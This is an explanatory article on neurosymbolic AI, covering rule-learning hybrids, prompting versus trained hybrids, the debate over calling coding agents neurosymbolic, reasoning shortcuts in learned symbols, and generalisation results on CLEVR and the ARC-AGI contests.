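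A bad rule would have the same power, so NeSyS has to select its rules carefully. It collects the language model's mistakes on a set of development questions and groups similar ones. For each group, GPT-5-mini writes a Python function to correct the mistake. NeSyS keeps the function only if it improves accuracy on these questions. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini can revise it up to three times. The language model then trains mainly on cases that the rules don't cover. After that, GPT-5-mini writes more rules for the mistakes that remain. GPT-5-mini is not used once the system is in operation.

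The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice test questions that the Llama version, with about one billion weights, answered correctly. ScienceWorld simulates elementary science experiments, WebShop is the online store, and PlanCraft is based on crafting in the game Minecraft.

| Environment | Language model | Rules | NeSyS (both) | Language model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
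| ScienceWorld | 61.7 | 54.7 | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| WebShop | 45.9 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 47.5 |
| PlanCraft | 75.4 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 80.5 |

In ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, the combination clearly beat either part. In WebShop, nearly all of the gain came from the rules. Zhao and colleagues also tested putting the rules into the prompt as text, which reached only 46.1 percent in WebShop, probably because small models tend not to follow such instructions. However, a larger model with four billion weights did slightly better in PlanCraft when it trained on all the data without rules, at 90.1 percent compared with 88.4 percent.

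NeSyS resembles a trained hybrid because its network and its rules each improve in response to the other's weaknesses. The main difference is that a language model writes the rules. Each new environment still needs its own set of rules.

### Prompting in place of training

A general model can also replace the other half of a hybrid by extracting symbols from raw input for a human-written program to use. Stein and colleagues argue that this neuro-symbolic prompting should largely replace training hybrids, because they believe such training has three pitfalls.

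The compute pitfall is that training a specialized network wastes computing power if a general model can already recognize the symbols. To test this, Stein and colleagues compared prompted models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with hybrids trained using the Scallop and ISED frameworks. The table shows which approach was more accurate on each task and by how much.

| Task | More accurate approach | Lead (percentage points) |
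|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | Training | 11 |
| Evaluate a handwritten arithmetic expression | Training | 25 |
| Work out a family relationship from a story | Prompting | 39 |
| Identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf | Training | 31 |
| Answer CLEVR questions | Prompting | 15 |

The trained hybrids scored higher on three of the five tasks, so these scores alone don't support replacing training. Part of the argument is that larger models generally came closer to the trained hybrids or overtook them. Stein and colleagues also question how the trained hybrids got their higher scores.

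Stein and colleagues begin their explanation with the data pitfall, in which a specialized network learns the quirks of its dataset. In one example, the last of five digits looks like a 1 but is labeled 2. Gemini reads it as a 1 and gets the sum wrong, while the trained network reads it as a 2 and gets the sum right. Stein and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorized the image. It may also have learned something useful about how people in this dataset write a 2.

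A test with noisy images gives stronger evidence. When Stein and colleagues added 3 percent random noise, accuracy on handwritten expressions fell by 21 points for the trained hybrid and 6 for the prompted model. On leaves, it fell by 11 points for the hybrid and 6 for the prompted model. The trained networks therefore depended more on exactly how their training images looked.

The program pitfall covers reasoning shortcuts and similar failures, in which false symbols lead to the right answer. The leaf program identifies a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one photograph, Gemini described the edge as smooth, so the program chose the wrong species. The trained network described the edge as finely toothed, which led to the right species, although the teeth are hard to see.

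Stein and colleagues looked at the cases where the trained hybrid was right and the prompted model was wrong. The hybrid had identified the correct symbols in none of these cases for family relationships, 14 percent for CLEVR and 16 percent for leaves. They also asked people to judge the leaf symbols, and most of these judges disagreed with the trained network about the edge and shape. The judges agreed so little with one another about texture that the photographs probably don't show it clearly.

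The trained hybrid is the better choice for someone who only wants the name of the plant. But its symbols aren't reliable enough to explain why the system chose that name, or to let someone use the same network with a different program.

Stein and colleagues accept that training is still useful when a general model knows too little about a specialized field or cannot run on a small device. In such cases they suggest training an existing general model further, or using one to produce a smaller specialized model.

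They consider choosing the symbols and program the main remaining problem. In their 2025 test, ChatGPT wrote the wrong code for a CLEVR question, and they warned that generated programs could do worse than plain prompting on such tasks. If a model can also choose the symbols and program well, people only need to state the request.

### Is a coding agent neurosymbolic?

Gupta and Kembhavi called VisProg neurosymbolic in 2022, but the label became more contentious when it was applied to a popular product. In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus called the agent neurosymbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* and described its success as a "massive vindication" of his views. As evidence, he pointed to a file with a 3,167-line section of IF-THEN logic, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He compared this to classical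 symbolic AI and argued that such methods, not scaling, make Claude Code better.

Critics reply that putting ordinary software around a model does not make the system neurosymbolic in the theory's sense. They argue that all software contains IF-THEN code, so by this standard any chatbot that checks a user's password would count. In their view, the code in the leaked file organizes calls to the language model, which performs the actual tasks. Some also accuse Marcus of weakening his claim from saying that AI needs symbolic reasoning to saying that AI products contain some conventional code.

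Chiatti and colleagues also use "neurosymbolic" broadly. They apply it to language models that run code, and even describe the code that connects the parts of industrial AI products as implicitly neurosymbolic. But they call that connecting code brittle and want to replace it with more principled methods, so they don't treat the field's aims as already met.

Fu and colleagues make the argument easier to settle by separating the abilities of the model itself, the software that developers provide around it, and the code that the agent writes during a task. The surrounding software, called a harness, includes the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Marcus's main evidence, the leaked file, belongs to the harness whether a person or a model wrote it, because it is the same for every task.

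The harness is enough to support the claim that Claude Code is more than a language model, but it doesn't show that symbols do any of the reasoning in a particular task. The evidence for that is the code the agent writes and runs, such as the program that adds up the expenses. Marcus also says that a model that calls code is relying on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. This argument is better than the one based on the leaked file, and the critics' comparison with a password check doesn't refute it.

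Neither kind of code shows that scaling was unimportant. Testing that would require comparing different models in the same harness, and the same model in different harnesses. The earlier results with Codex and CodeGen suggest that the model matters a great deal, since both wrote programs for the same interpreter and one solved more than five times as many problems as the other.

Whether Marcus was right depends on which of his claims we consider. The programs that coding agents write are full of the operations on variables that he called for in 2020, and a code-writing model can solve his copying problem with a single line. But the network learned to write that line from examples, without a built-in symbolic layer, as supporters of end-to-end training would have hoped.

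## Do the learned symbols mean what their designers intended?

A code-writing model that names a variable `muffins` has already learned a meaning for that word from text, but the outputs of a trained hybrid's network have no meaning when training starts. In DeepProbLog's digit-addition program, the designer names one of the network's ten outputs "3". If the training data has labels only for the sums, nothing else connects that output to pictures of a 3, and the network may learn to produce the right sums from the wrong digits.

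### Right answers from wrong symbols

Researchers call this outcome a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define it formally. Given an input *x*, the network assigns a probability p(c | x) to each combination of concepts *c*. As in the earlier digit-addition example, DeepProbLog's probability for an answer *y* is a sum over these combinations:

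p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over every c whose answer is y

Training tries to maximize the likelihood, which is the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples. A concept distribution p(c | x) is a reasoning shortcut if it meets two conditions:

1. Its likelihood on the training labels is as high as the network can reach.
2. It differs from the true distribution of the concepts.

The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. Further training tends to correct ordinary mistakes because they lower the likelihood, but a shortcut already achieves the highest possible likelihood, so gradient descent does not move the network away from it.

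Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a small case. The training images show only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose the network reads each image separately. The first sum forces it to read a 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read a 1 as 1. The other two sums are less strict. If the network reads a 2 as the value *a*, it only has to read a 3 as 5 − *a* and a 4 as 6 − *a*. With values from 0 to 9, this leaves six consistent readings:

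| "2" read as | "3" read as | "4" read as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

If the network can output only the values 0 to 4, three readings remain, with the digit 2 read as 2, 3 or 4. Every reading in the table gets all the training sums right, but only the intended one gives 7 for the new sum 3 + 4. Requiring each digit to have a different value would rule out all the wrong readings here, because each assigns the same value to two digits.

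### The car and the ambulance

Marconato and colleagues also describe a more dangerous case. A self-driving car has a rule that it must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Its network is trained on scenes labeled only "stop" or "go", and it learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops every time it should. Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that the vehicle may cross on red in an emergency. During an emergency, the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, and the rules let the ambulance drive on.

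More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, even if the training scenes had included every combination of pedestrians and traffic lights. The original rule treats the two concepts alike, so confusing them never changes the answer.

In their review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues stress that shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate answers under the original rules and in familiar conditions. They do harm when people reuse the concepts with other rules or rely on them for an explanation. For instance, the car's explanation for stopping would be a red light when the road had only a pedestrian on it. Formal checks also lose their value, since a proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on gives little assurance that it will stop for real pedestrians.

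### Scoring the concepts as well as the answers

To measure how often shortcuts occur, researchers need data with concept labels that they can hide during training and use for testing. Marconato and colleagues used a version of digit addition that includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A network can therefore swap even digits for odd ones without changing the sums. For example, reading a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7 still gives 12.

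The researchers tested DeepProbLog and two other kinds of hybrid: semantic loss, which turns the rules into a training penalty, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with four possible actions and 21 concepts such as "road clear". The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a system finds most cases of each class and raises few false alarms.

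| Task | System | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd digit pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd digit pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The concept scores on digits are far below chance, which is about one digit in ten. The networks had learned to tell the digits apart well enough to add them, but had given nearly all of them the wrong values. On driving scenes, the network often output the same set of concepts for every scene that called for a particular action.

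A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained digit readers without any labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never calling a turned image a 9. The network trained with semantic loss never called a turned test image of a 6 a 9, and it recognized none of the 6s. DeepProbLog also recognized none. Takemura and Inoue's method recognized 92.3 percent, and DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, recognized 97.7 percent.

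### When only one reading is possible

Rules can make shortcuts possible, in part, by giving the same answer for several combinations of concepts. If *M* combinations share an answer, a sufficiently flexible network can map each of them to any of the *M*, which gives M^M possible mappings. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, so this sum alone allows 9⁹ mappings, or about 387 million. In an extreme example from Marra and colleagues, the only supervision is that the digits in two images must add up to the digit in a third. A network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0.

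Having the network process each image separately can remove most of these possibilities. The figure of 387 million assumes that it processes both images together, so it could output "0 and 8" for every pair that adds up to 8. Marconato and colleagues trained networks of this kind on all 100 pairs of digits. Of the DeepProbLog runs that got nearly all the sums right, 96.7 percent had learned a shortcut. When the network processed each image separately, none had.

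DeepProbLog can learn digits from sums because it normally reads each digit separately. If the network reads a 6 as the value *v*, then two sixes give 2*v*. The label for that pair is 12, so *v* must be 6. The same argument fixes the value of every other digit, as long as the training data include that digit paired with itself.

Reading each symbol separately doesn't prevent shortcuts for every rule. Suppose the answer is whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets this right. According to Marconato and colleagues' review, a network that sees both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts on this task, and reading the bits separately eliminates all but the one that swaps 0 and 1.

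The third factor is how much of the problem the data cover. The networks tested on even and odd pairs read each digit separately and still failed, because the data never paired an even digit with an odd one. In the example with four sums, adding one sum, 0 + 2 = 2, would determine the value of 2 and therefore the values of 3 and 4.

Designers can check for shortcuts before training. An obvious first check is whether any two concepts could be swapped without changing an answer, but Takemura and colleagues prove that shortcuts can remain even when no such swap exists. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 0 following 2. The symbols could instead stand for 1, 2 and 0 without breaking the rules, even though swapping any two values would break them.

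Takemura and colleagues therefore use a solver to search for every alternative reading. In the worst case this is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, but their search took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks. It found 35 shortcuts for the even and odd pairs, and fixing the values of two digits removed them all. For the driving task, the search stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts, its limit. The most successful repair had to fix all 21 concepts, which amounts to telling the system what every symbol means. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the researchers used only a few made-up scenes, and real training data would rule out more readings.

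### Labels and concept bottlenecks

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts in the training examples. A concept bottleneck model relies completely on these labels. A network learns to predict the concepts, and a second stage computes the answer from the predictions. A user can inspect a predicted concept and correct it if it's wrong.

These models need the labels that trained hybrids were supposed to make unnecessary, and their designers have to choose the concepts in advance. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that the models are also prone to leakage when labels are scarce, meaning that a concept's output carries information about something else. For instance, a network might output 0.9 for "red light" when a pedestrian is also present and 0.8 otherwise, and the second stage could learn to use the difference.

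On the driving task, adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A type of concept bottleneck model scored 62.1 on concepts and 70.8 on actions. The labels helped considerably, but shortcuts alone can't explain the remaining 40 or so points of error. Some of the labels were poor. In many scenes, annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent.

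### Cheaper remedies

Several methods try to make the network learn the intended concepts with few or no labels. In reconstruction, a second network redraws the image from the concepts and a description of the handwriting style. This should stop the first network from merging two digits, because the redrawing would then fail. But it can't detect a consistent swap, since a network that labels every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2 has lost no information. Entropy regularization rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often.

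A more effective method is to train on several tasks at once. In the four-sum example, suppose the products also had labels. The network would then need a value of *a* that satisfies both *a* × (5 − *a*) = 6, which allows only 2 and 3, and *a* × (6 − *a*) = 8, which allows only 2 and 4, so it would have to choose the correct value, 2. Marconato and colleagues tested this method on a small set of digit pairs. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it trained on sums alone, 37.6 on products alone, and 99.8 on both. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and has its own labels.

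*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes instead. The network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype for a digit is the average vector of its labeled examples. To compute the probability of each digit for a new image, the network applies softmax to the negative squared distances between the image's vector and the prototypes. If the squared distances are 1 from the prototype for 2 and 3 from the prototype for 3, and no other prototypes are close, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training on sums then adjusts the vectors, but an unlabeled 2 usually starts out closer to the labeled 2 than to the other labeled digits, which makes a swap less likely.

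They compared the methods on the even and odd pairs. The table gives concept scores on the same scale of 0 to 100.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy regularization | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| All three of these together | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labeled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

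Ten labeled images thus worked as well as three other remedies combined, and much better when the system was trained with semantic loss. How the system used the labels also mattered. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained DeepProbLog's network on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies, its concept score reached only 55.

Prototypes worked less well outside this test. On a task with colored shapes, DeepProbLog's concept score was 94 when every concept had a labeled example but 42 when two concepts had none. On driving scenes, 126 labeled images raised the score only from 8 to 16, and scores varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain. These driving scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which came from a different setup. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* says that designers must also derive a new loss by hand for each task.

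### Why one possible reading may not be enough

Takemura and Inoue tried to reduce shortcuts by changing the feedback the network gets from the symbolic layer. Their method uses a form of differentiable logic programming and writes the rules as a matrix in which each entry refers to a specific statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". When the network's output breaks a rule, the gradient goes directly to the statements involved.

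Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on the four sums and then added more sums. The table shows the percentage of digits from 0 to 4 that each system read correctly.

| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1 | 41.0 | 0.2 |
| Also 0 + 2 = 2 | 68.3 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| Also 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.2 |

NeurASP, another hybrid, uses a logic solver during training. A system would get the 41 percent score if it read every 0 and 1 correctly and misread every 2, 3 and 4, because zeros and ones make up about 41 percent of these test images. Every wrong reading in the earlier table follows this pattern.

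After the fifth sum, only the intended reading fits the data, but the matrix method still got nearly a third of the digits wrong. Ruling out shortcuts in theory therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts. DeepProbLog's score of 0.2 percent is harder to explain. Even a shortcut would read zeros and ones correctly, which suggests that its training failed in some other way. The score therefore isn't good evidence that DeepProbLog is especially prone to shortcuts.

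The rules also gave the matrix method some help. Its rule for the sum 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3, rather than any pair that adds up to 5, so it partly identifies the digits for the system. But this help wasn't essential, since the version of NeurASP in the table used ordinary addition and did equally well with all the sums.

### Reporting doubt about a concept

If the data don't determine what a symbol means, a system could at least report the uncertainty. In the four-sum example, it would put all its probability on one value for a zero or a one, but divide it among six values for a 2. A person could then see that a 2 needs a label, and that one label would determine the rest. BEARS, a method from 2024, takes this approach. According to Andolfi and Giunchiglia, it warns users about shortcuts and helps them choose which examples to label, but doesn't try to prevent the shortcuts.

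Many hybrids can't express this kind of doubt, because they treat the concepts in an input as independent. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to two readings: the correct one, and one that swaps 2 and 3. For a picture of 2 + 3, both readings give 5. But if the system stores only a 50 percent chance of each value for each digit, it also has to allow for 2 + 2 and 3 + 3, and the probability of 5 falls to 50 percent. Training penalizes this, which pushes the system towards complete confidence in one of the readings, possibly the wrong one. Takemura and colleagues credit Emile van Krieken and colleagues with demonstrating this problem in 2025.

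### Do pretrained models bring the right meanings?

A pretrained vision-language model seems to avoid the problem. It learned "pedestrian" and "red light" from huge numbers of captioned images, where confusing the two would have caused errors. If a system gets its concepts from such a model and doesn't train it on the final answers, nothing in the training favors a shortcut. In the leaf experiment by Stein and colleagues, training on species names produced unreliable symbols, which supports this view.

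But a pretrained model can still be wrong about a concept, as Gemini was about the toothed leaf. The model may also apply a concept differently than the designer intended. For example, a traffic rule might count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, while the model calls that person a cyclist. Marra and colleagues warn that label-free concept bottleneck models, which use pretrained models to name concepts so that people don't have to label them, may inherit mismatches in meaning along with useful knowledge. They don't measure how often this happens. Shortcuts could also return if developers train a pretrained model further on final answers alone.

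A direct test would use driving scenes reserved for testing, with carefully checked concept labels. Researchers could compare a trained hybrid, a pretrained model that only answers questions about the concepts, and the same pretrained model after further training on driving actions. They would score both concepts and actions, and record which concepts each system mistakes for which others. Then they would switch to the ambulance's rules without retraining. If pretraining solves the problem, the further training should improve the actions without making concept predictions less accurate, and the system should still stop for pedestrians under the new rules. If the actions improve but the concept predictions get worse, the model has learned a shortcut despite having learned the words' meanings in pretraining.

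## Does explicit structure improve generalisation and save data?

Doubts about what a system's symbols mean might be acceptable if explicit rules brought enough other benefits. Supporters of hybrids expect three:

- **Fewer training examples:** the network doesn't have to learn what a person has already written down.
- **New combinations:** a system that knows "purple" and "cube" should recognize a purple cube even if it has never seen one.
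- **Larger problems:** a system that has practiced on two-digit sums should also manage ten-digit ones.

Marra and colleagues still describe these benefits as hypotheses in their 2026 review. Each needs its own test, because a system can have one without the others.

### Fewer training examples

The best-known evidence on whether structure saves data comes from the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which turns questions about CLEVR's pictures into programs. It trained on 5,000 of the 70,000 training images. Mao and colleagues compared it with MAC, an end-to-end network, and with TbD, a module network that learned from labeled programs. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

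| System | All training images | A tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7 | 68.4 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |

In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, lead author Jiayuan Mao said that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. She said her approach needs a tenth of that, and still reaches 92 percent accuracy with about 7,000 examples, or 1 percent of the data. The saving is smaller in questions than in images, because Mao and colleagues generated 20 questions for each of the 5,000 images, for a total of 100,000 questions, a seventh of the full set.

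These counts exclude another 4,000 labeled images used to train the Concept Learner's detector, nearly as many as the system itself used. They also exclude the work people did to write its language, word list and curriculum.

Mao and colleagues attribute the Concept Learner's efficiency to having a programmer define operations such as "filter" and "count" in advance. TbD also breaks questions into explicit steps, but its steps are small neural networks that have to learn from examples what these operations mean. TbD scored lowest, so explicit steps alone don't explain the Concept Learner's lead. The detector alone doesn't explain it either, because MAC's score with a tenth of the images rose by only about one point when Mao and colleagues gave it the outlines of the objects.

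The operations also suit the test unusually well, because a computer generated CLEVR's questions from programs much like the ones the Concept Learner writes. The designers therefore built most of the questions' structure into the system by hand, which is partly why it needed fewer examples.

The lead was smaller when the systems had to learn one new concept. Mao and colleagues trained several systems on pictures without any purple objects and then gave them 100 pictures that contained some. The Concept Learner answered 93.9 percent of the questions about such pictures correctly, 6.1 points more than TbD. All the systems had a question parser pretrained on the full dataset, so they had to learn only what purple looks like.

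End-to-end networks can also save data. Ding and colleagues report that Aloe, tested on CLEVRER's videos of colliding objects, matched the best earlier models with 40 percent less training data. Its object slots and masked prediction help it learn from the videos themselves, and neither requires a symbolic layer.

A 40 percent saving is much smaller than the Concept Learner's, but the two figures come from different tests and comparisons with different systems. Together they suggest that hand-written operations save the most data when they fit the task closely, and that a better training method can make up for not having them.

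### New combinations of familiar parts

CLEVR-CoGenT tests whether a system can separate an object's color from its shape. In the training pictures, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. A second set of pictures swaps the two groups of colors. A network that has learned to recognize cylinders partly by their redness will do well on the first set but mistake red cubes for cylinders in the second.

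The Concept Learner made this kind of mistake when it learned its visual concepts directly from the training pictures. Its symbolic layer couldn't prevent this, because Filter(Cube) selects whatever the network classifies as a cube, and the rules don't describe what a cube looks like.

Mao and colleagues solved the problem by pretraining the small networks that extract color and shape, and then freezing them. The system scored 98.8 percent on the familiar combinations and 98.9 percent on the swapped ones. When Perez and colleagues tested FiLM, an end-to-end network, its score fell from about 98 percent to about 76 percent. But FiLM had no such pretraining, so the difference between the two systems doesn't measure the effect of explicit rules.

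CLOSURE, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests new combinations of phrases instead. CLEVR's training questions include phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube", but only in certain kinds of sentence. CLOSURE puts them into other kinds, so a question might ask how many things are either spheres or the same size as the brown cube.

Networks with nearly perfect scores on CLEVR often failed on these questions. A module network also did badly, even when given the correct program for each question. Its modules had learned to work with the modules they were connected to during training, and became unreliable in new arrangements. Hand-written operations don't have this weakness, because the code for "or" does the same thing wherever it appears. A hybrid with such operations can still fail if its neural parser turns the unfamiliar question into the wrong program.

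Explicit rules help a system handle new combinations of operations, as long as the operations are exact. They help little with new combinations of visual features, because the network has to separate those features before the rules can apply to them.

### Problems larger than those in training

Mao and colleagues also trained systems on small scenes (fewer than six objects) with short questions and tested them on larger scenes with longer ones. The Concept Learner scored 98.9 percent on the small, simple cases and 98.8 percent on the full range, while TbD fell from 98.8 to 91.9 percent. MAC fell from 97.3 to 92.9 percent on larger scenes with short questions.

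Two design choices affect this result in opposite directions. The parsers in the Concept Learner and TbD had already been trained on the full dataset, including long questions, so the test measured only how well the systems executed longer programs. Mao and colleagues also removed questions that required counting more than six objects, because the other systems couldn't count sets of arbitrary size. This made the test easier for those systems.

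When people write the rule, as in DeepProbLog's digit addition, it is no surprise that the system succeeds on larger problems. It is more impressive if a system learns a rule from small problems and then applies it to large ones.

Neural Logic Machines, which Honghua Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, are designed to generalise to larger inputs than they were trained on. They keep tables of facts about objects and pairs of objects, and apply the same small network to every entry. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number in a list. For each number *x*, the system can check whether any other number is less than *x*. If none is, *x* is the smallest. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the list, so weights that work for 5 numbers can also work for 50.

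The same approach applies to graphs, which are sets of points, some of which are connected. In a graph of any size, two points are two steps apart if some third point connects to both. Marra and colleagues report that Neural Logic Machines learned from small sorting and graph problems and then succeeded on larger ones.

These machines must treat all objects alike and combine facts in ways that resemble "for every" and "there exists", but their designers give them no rule for sorting. The gain on larger problems therefore comes from structure rather than knowledge about the particular task. Marcus's copying network lacked this structure because each of its outputs had separate weights, and so it failed.

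Marra and colleagues also cite a 2023 method by Anji Liu and colleagues that trains a neural and a symbolic part jointly. It did better than neural networks alone when the test moved from shorter to longer additions, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

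The Tower of Hanoi shows why an explicit rule is so useful here. To move a stack of *n* disks, a player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the goal, and then moves the others on top of it. In Python:

```
def move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

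The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The same program solves both, but a network that has learned only which move tends to follow which arrangement of three disks is not guaranteed to solve the puzzle with ten.

These results are encouraging, but they come from puzzles whose rules are exact and stay the same at every size. Marra and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting. For example, a rule about how traffic flows through a village may not hold in a city.

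### Finding a program or predicting the grid

The colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI allow a more direct comparison, because a system can attempt the same puzzle with or without an explicit rule. In induction, the system searches for a program that turns each example's "before" grid into its "after" grid, and runs that program on the test grid. In transduction, a network predicts the test grid's "after" grid directly from the examples and the test grid.

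According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), purely learned approaches historically did worse than symbolic search. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on more equal terms by training the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, once to write programs and once to predict grids.

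The researchers wrote 160 Python programs by hand, each of which solves one ARC puzzle and can generate new grids for it. Language models then mixed and altered these programs to produce hundreds of thousands of new training puzzles. The grid-predicting model trained on grids that the programs had produced, so it learned much of the knowledge built into the programs without writing any itself.

The inductive system wrote up to 20,000 programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced all the examples. About 9 percent of those programs still gave the wrong test grid. A transductive system can't check its answer this way, but it always predicts a grid. The researchers therefore combined the two, using a program if one fitted the examples and the predicted grid otherwise.

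They also tried test-time training, which briefly trains the grid-predicting model further while it works on the test puzzles. The table shows the percentage of 400 puzzles from the original ARC-AGI that each method solved within two attempts.

| Training puzzles | Induction | Transduction | Transduction with test-time methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.5 | 19.3 | 29.8 | 43.3 |
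| 400,000 | 38.0 | 29.1 | 43.0 | 56.8 |

The first row is the fairer comparison, because the larger set includes 100,000 examples for transduction only. In that row, generating programs outperformed direct prediction by 11 points, but test-time training removed nearly all the difference. The average person solves 60.2 percent of these puzzles.

Combining programs with direct prediction helped because each solved many puzzles that the other missed. This was still true when Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points. Programs were better at counting and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better at judgments that are hard to write as code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

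Induction also needed far more attempts than transduction, which made it less useful when time was short. To fit the limits of the ARC Prize contest, Li and colleagues cut their system down to a few hundred programs per puzzle. On the contest's private puzzles, induction then solved 4 percent and transduction 18 percent.

The 2024 contest had a similar outcome. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using either method alone scored around 40 percent, and that all the top-scoring entries combined the two.

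### From 24 to 91 percent

In 2025 the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC won with a score of 24.03 percent. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, NVARC relied on test-time training and large amounts of synthetic data. The paper awards were more evenly divided, with first place going to a study of very small neural networks and second place to one on evolutionary program search with language models, according to the ARC Prize results page.

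Case and Danger combined NVARC with AlexNot, their purely symbolic program. AlexNot takes under five minutes to run on all 240 hidden puzzles on the contest's hardware, which leaves almost all of the allotted time for the neural system. The combined system scored 31.53 percent on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest.

That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score, but part of the gap may come from a difference in puzzles. ARC Prize explains that the live leaderboard and the final ranking use different sets of 120 puzzles. Even so, the result is consistent with the 2024 finding that the two approaches solve different puzzles. Here the symbolic part also used no training data and took very little computing time.

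In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85 percent, and the winner reached 91.25 percent. The two methods have merged closely, as in Frieder's entry, where coding agents write and test programs and another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. Frieder compressed the underlying language model's 176 billion weights so that it could run on the contest's hardware. He attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

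The jump from 24 to 91 percent therefore doesn't show whether explicit structure helps. Between the two contests, entrants got both stronger language models and better ways to write and test programs. Networks without general pretraining improved much less. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44 percent of the original ARC-AGI but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Even the 76-million-weight network that outscored AlexNot scored far below the 2026 winner.

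### The same model with and without a written rule

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than people need on their first try.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program. Their system, Schema, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan the next moves. With the same weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema and 13.33 percent without it.

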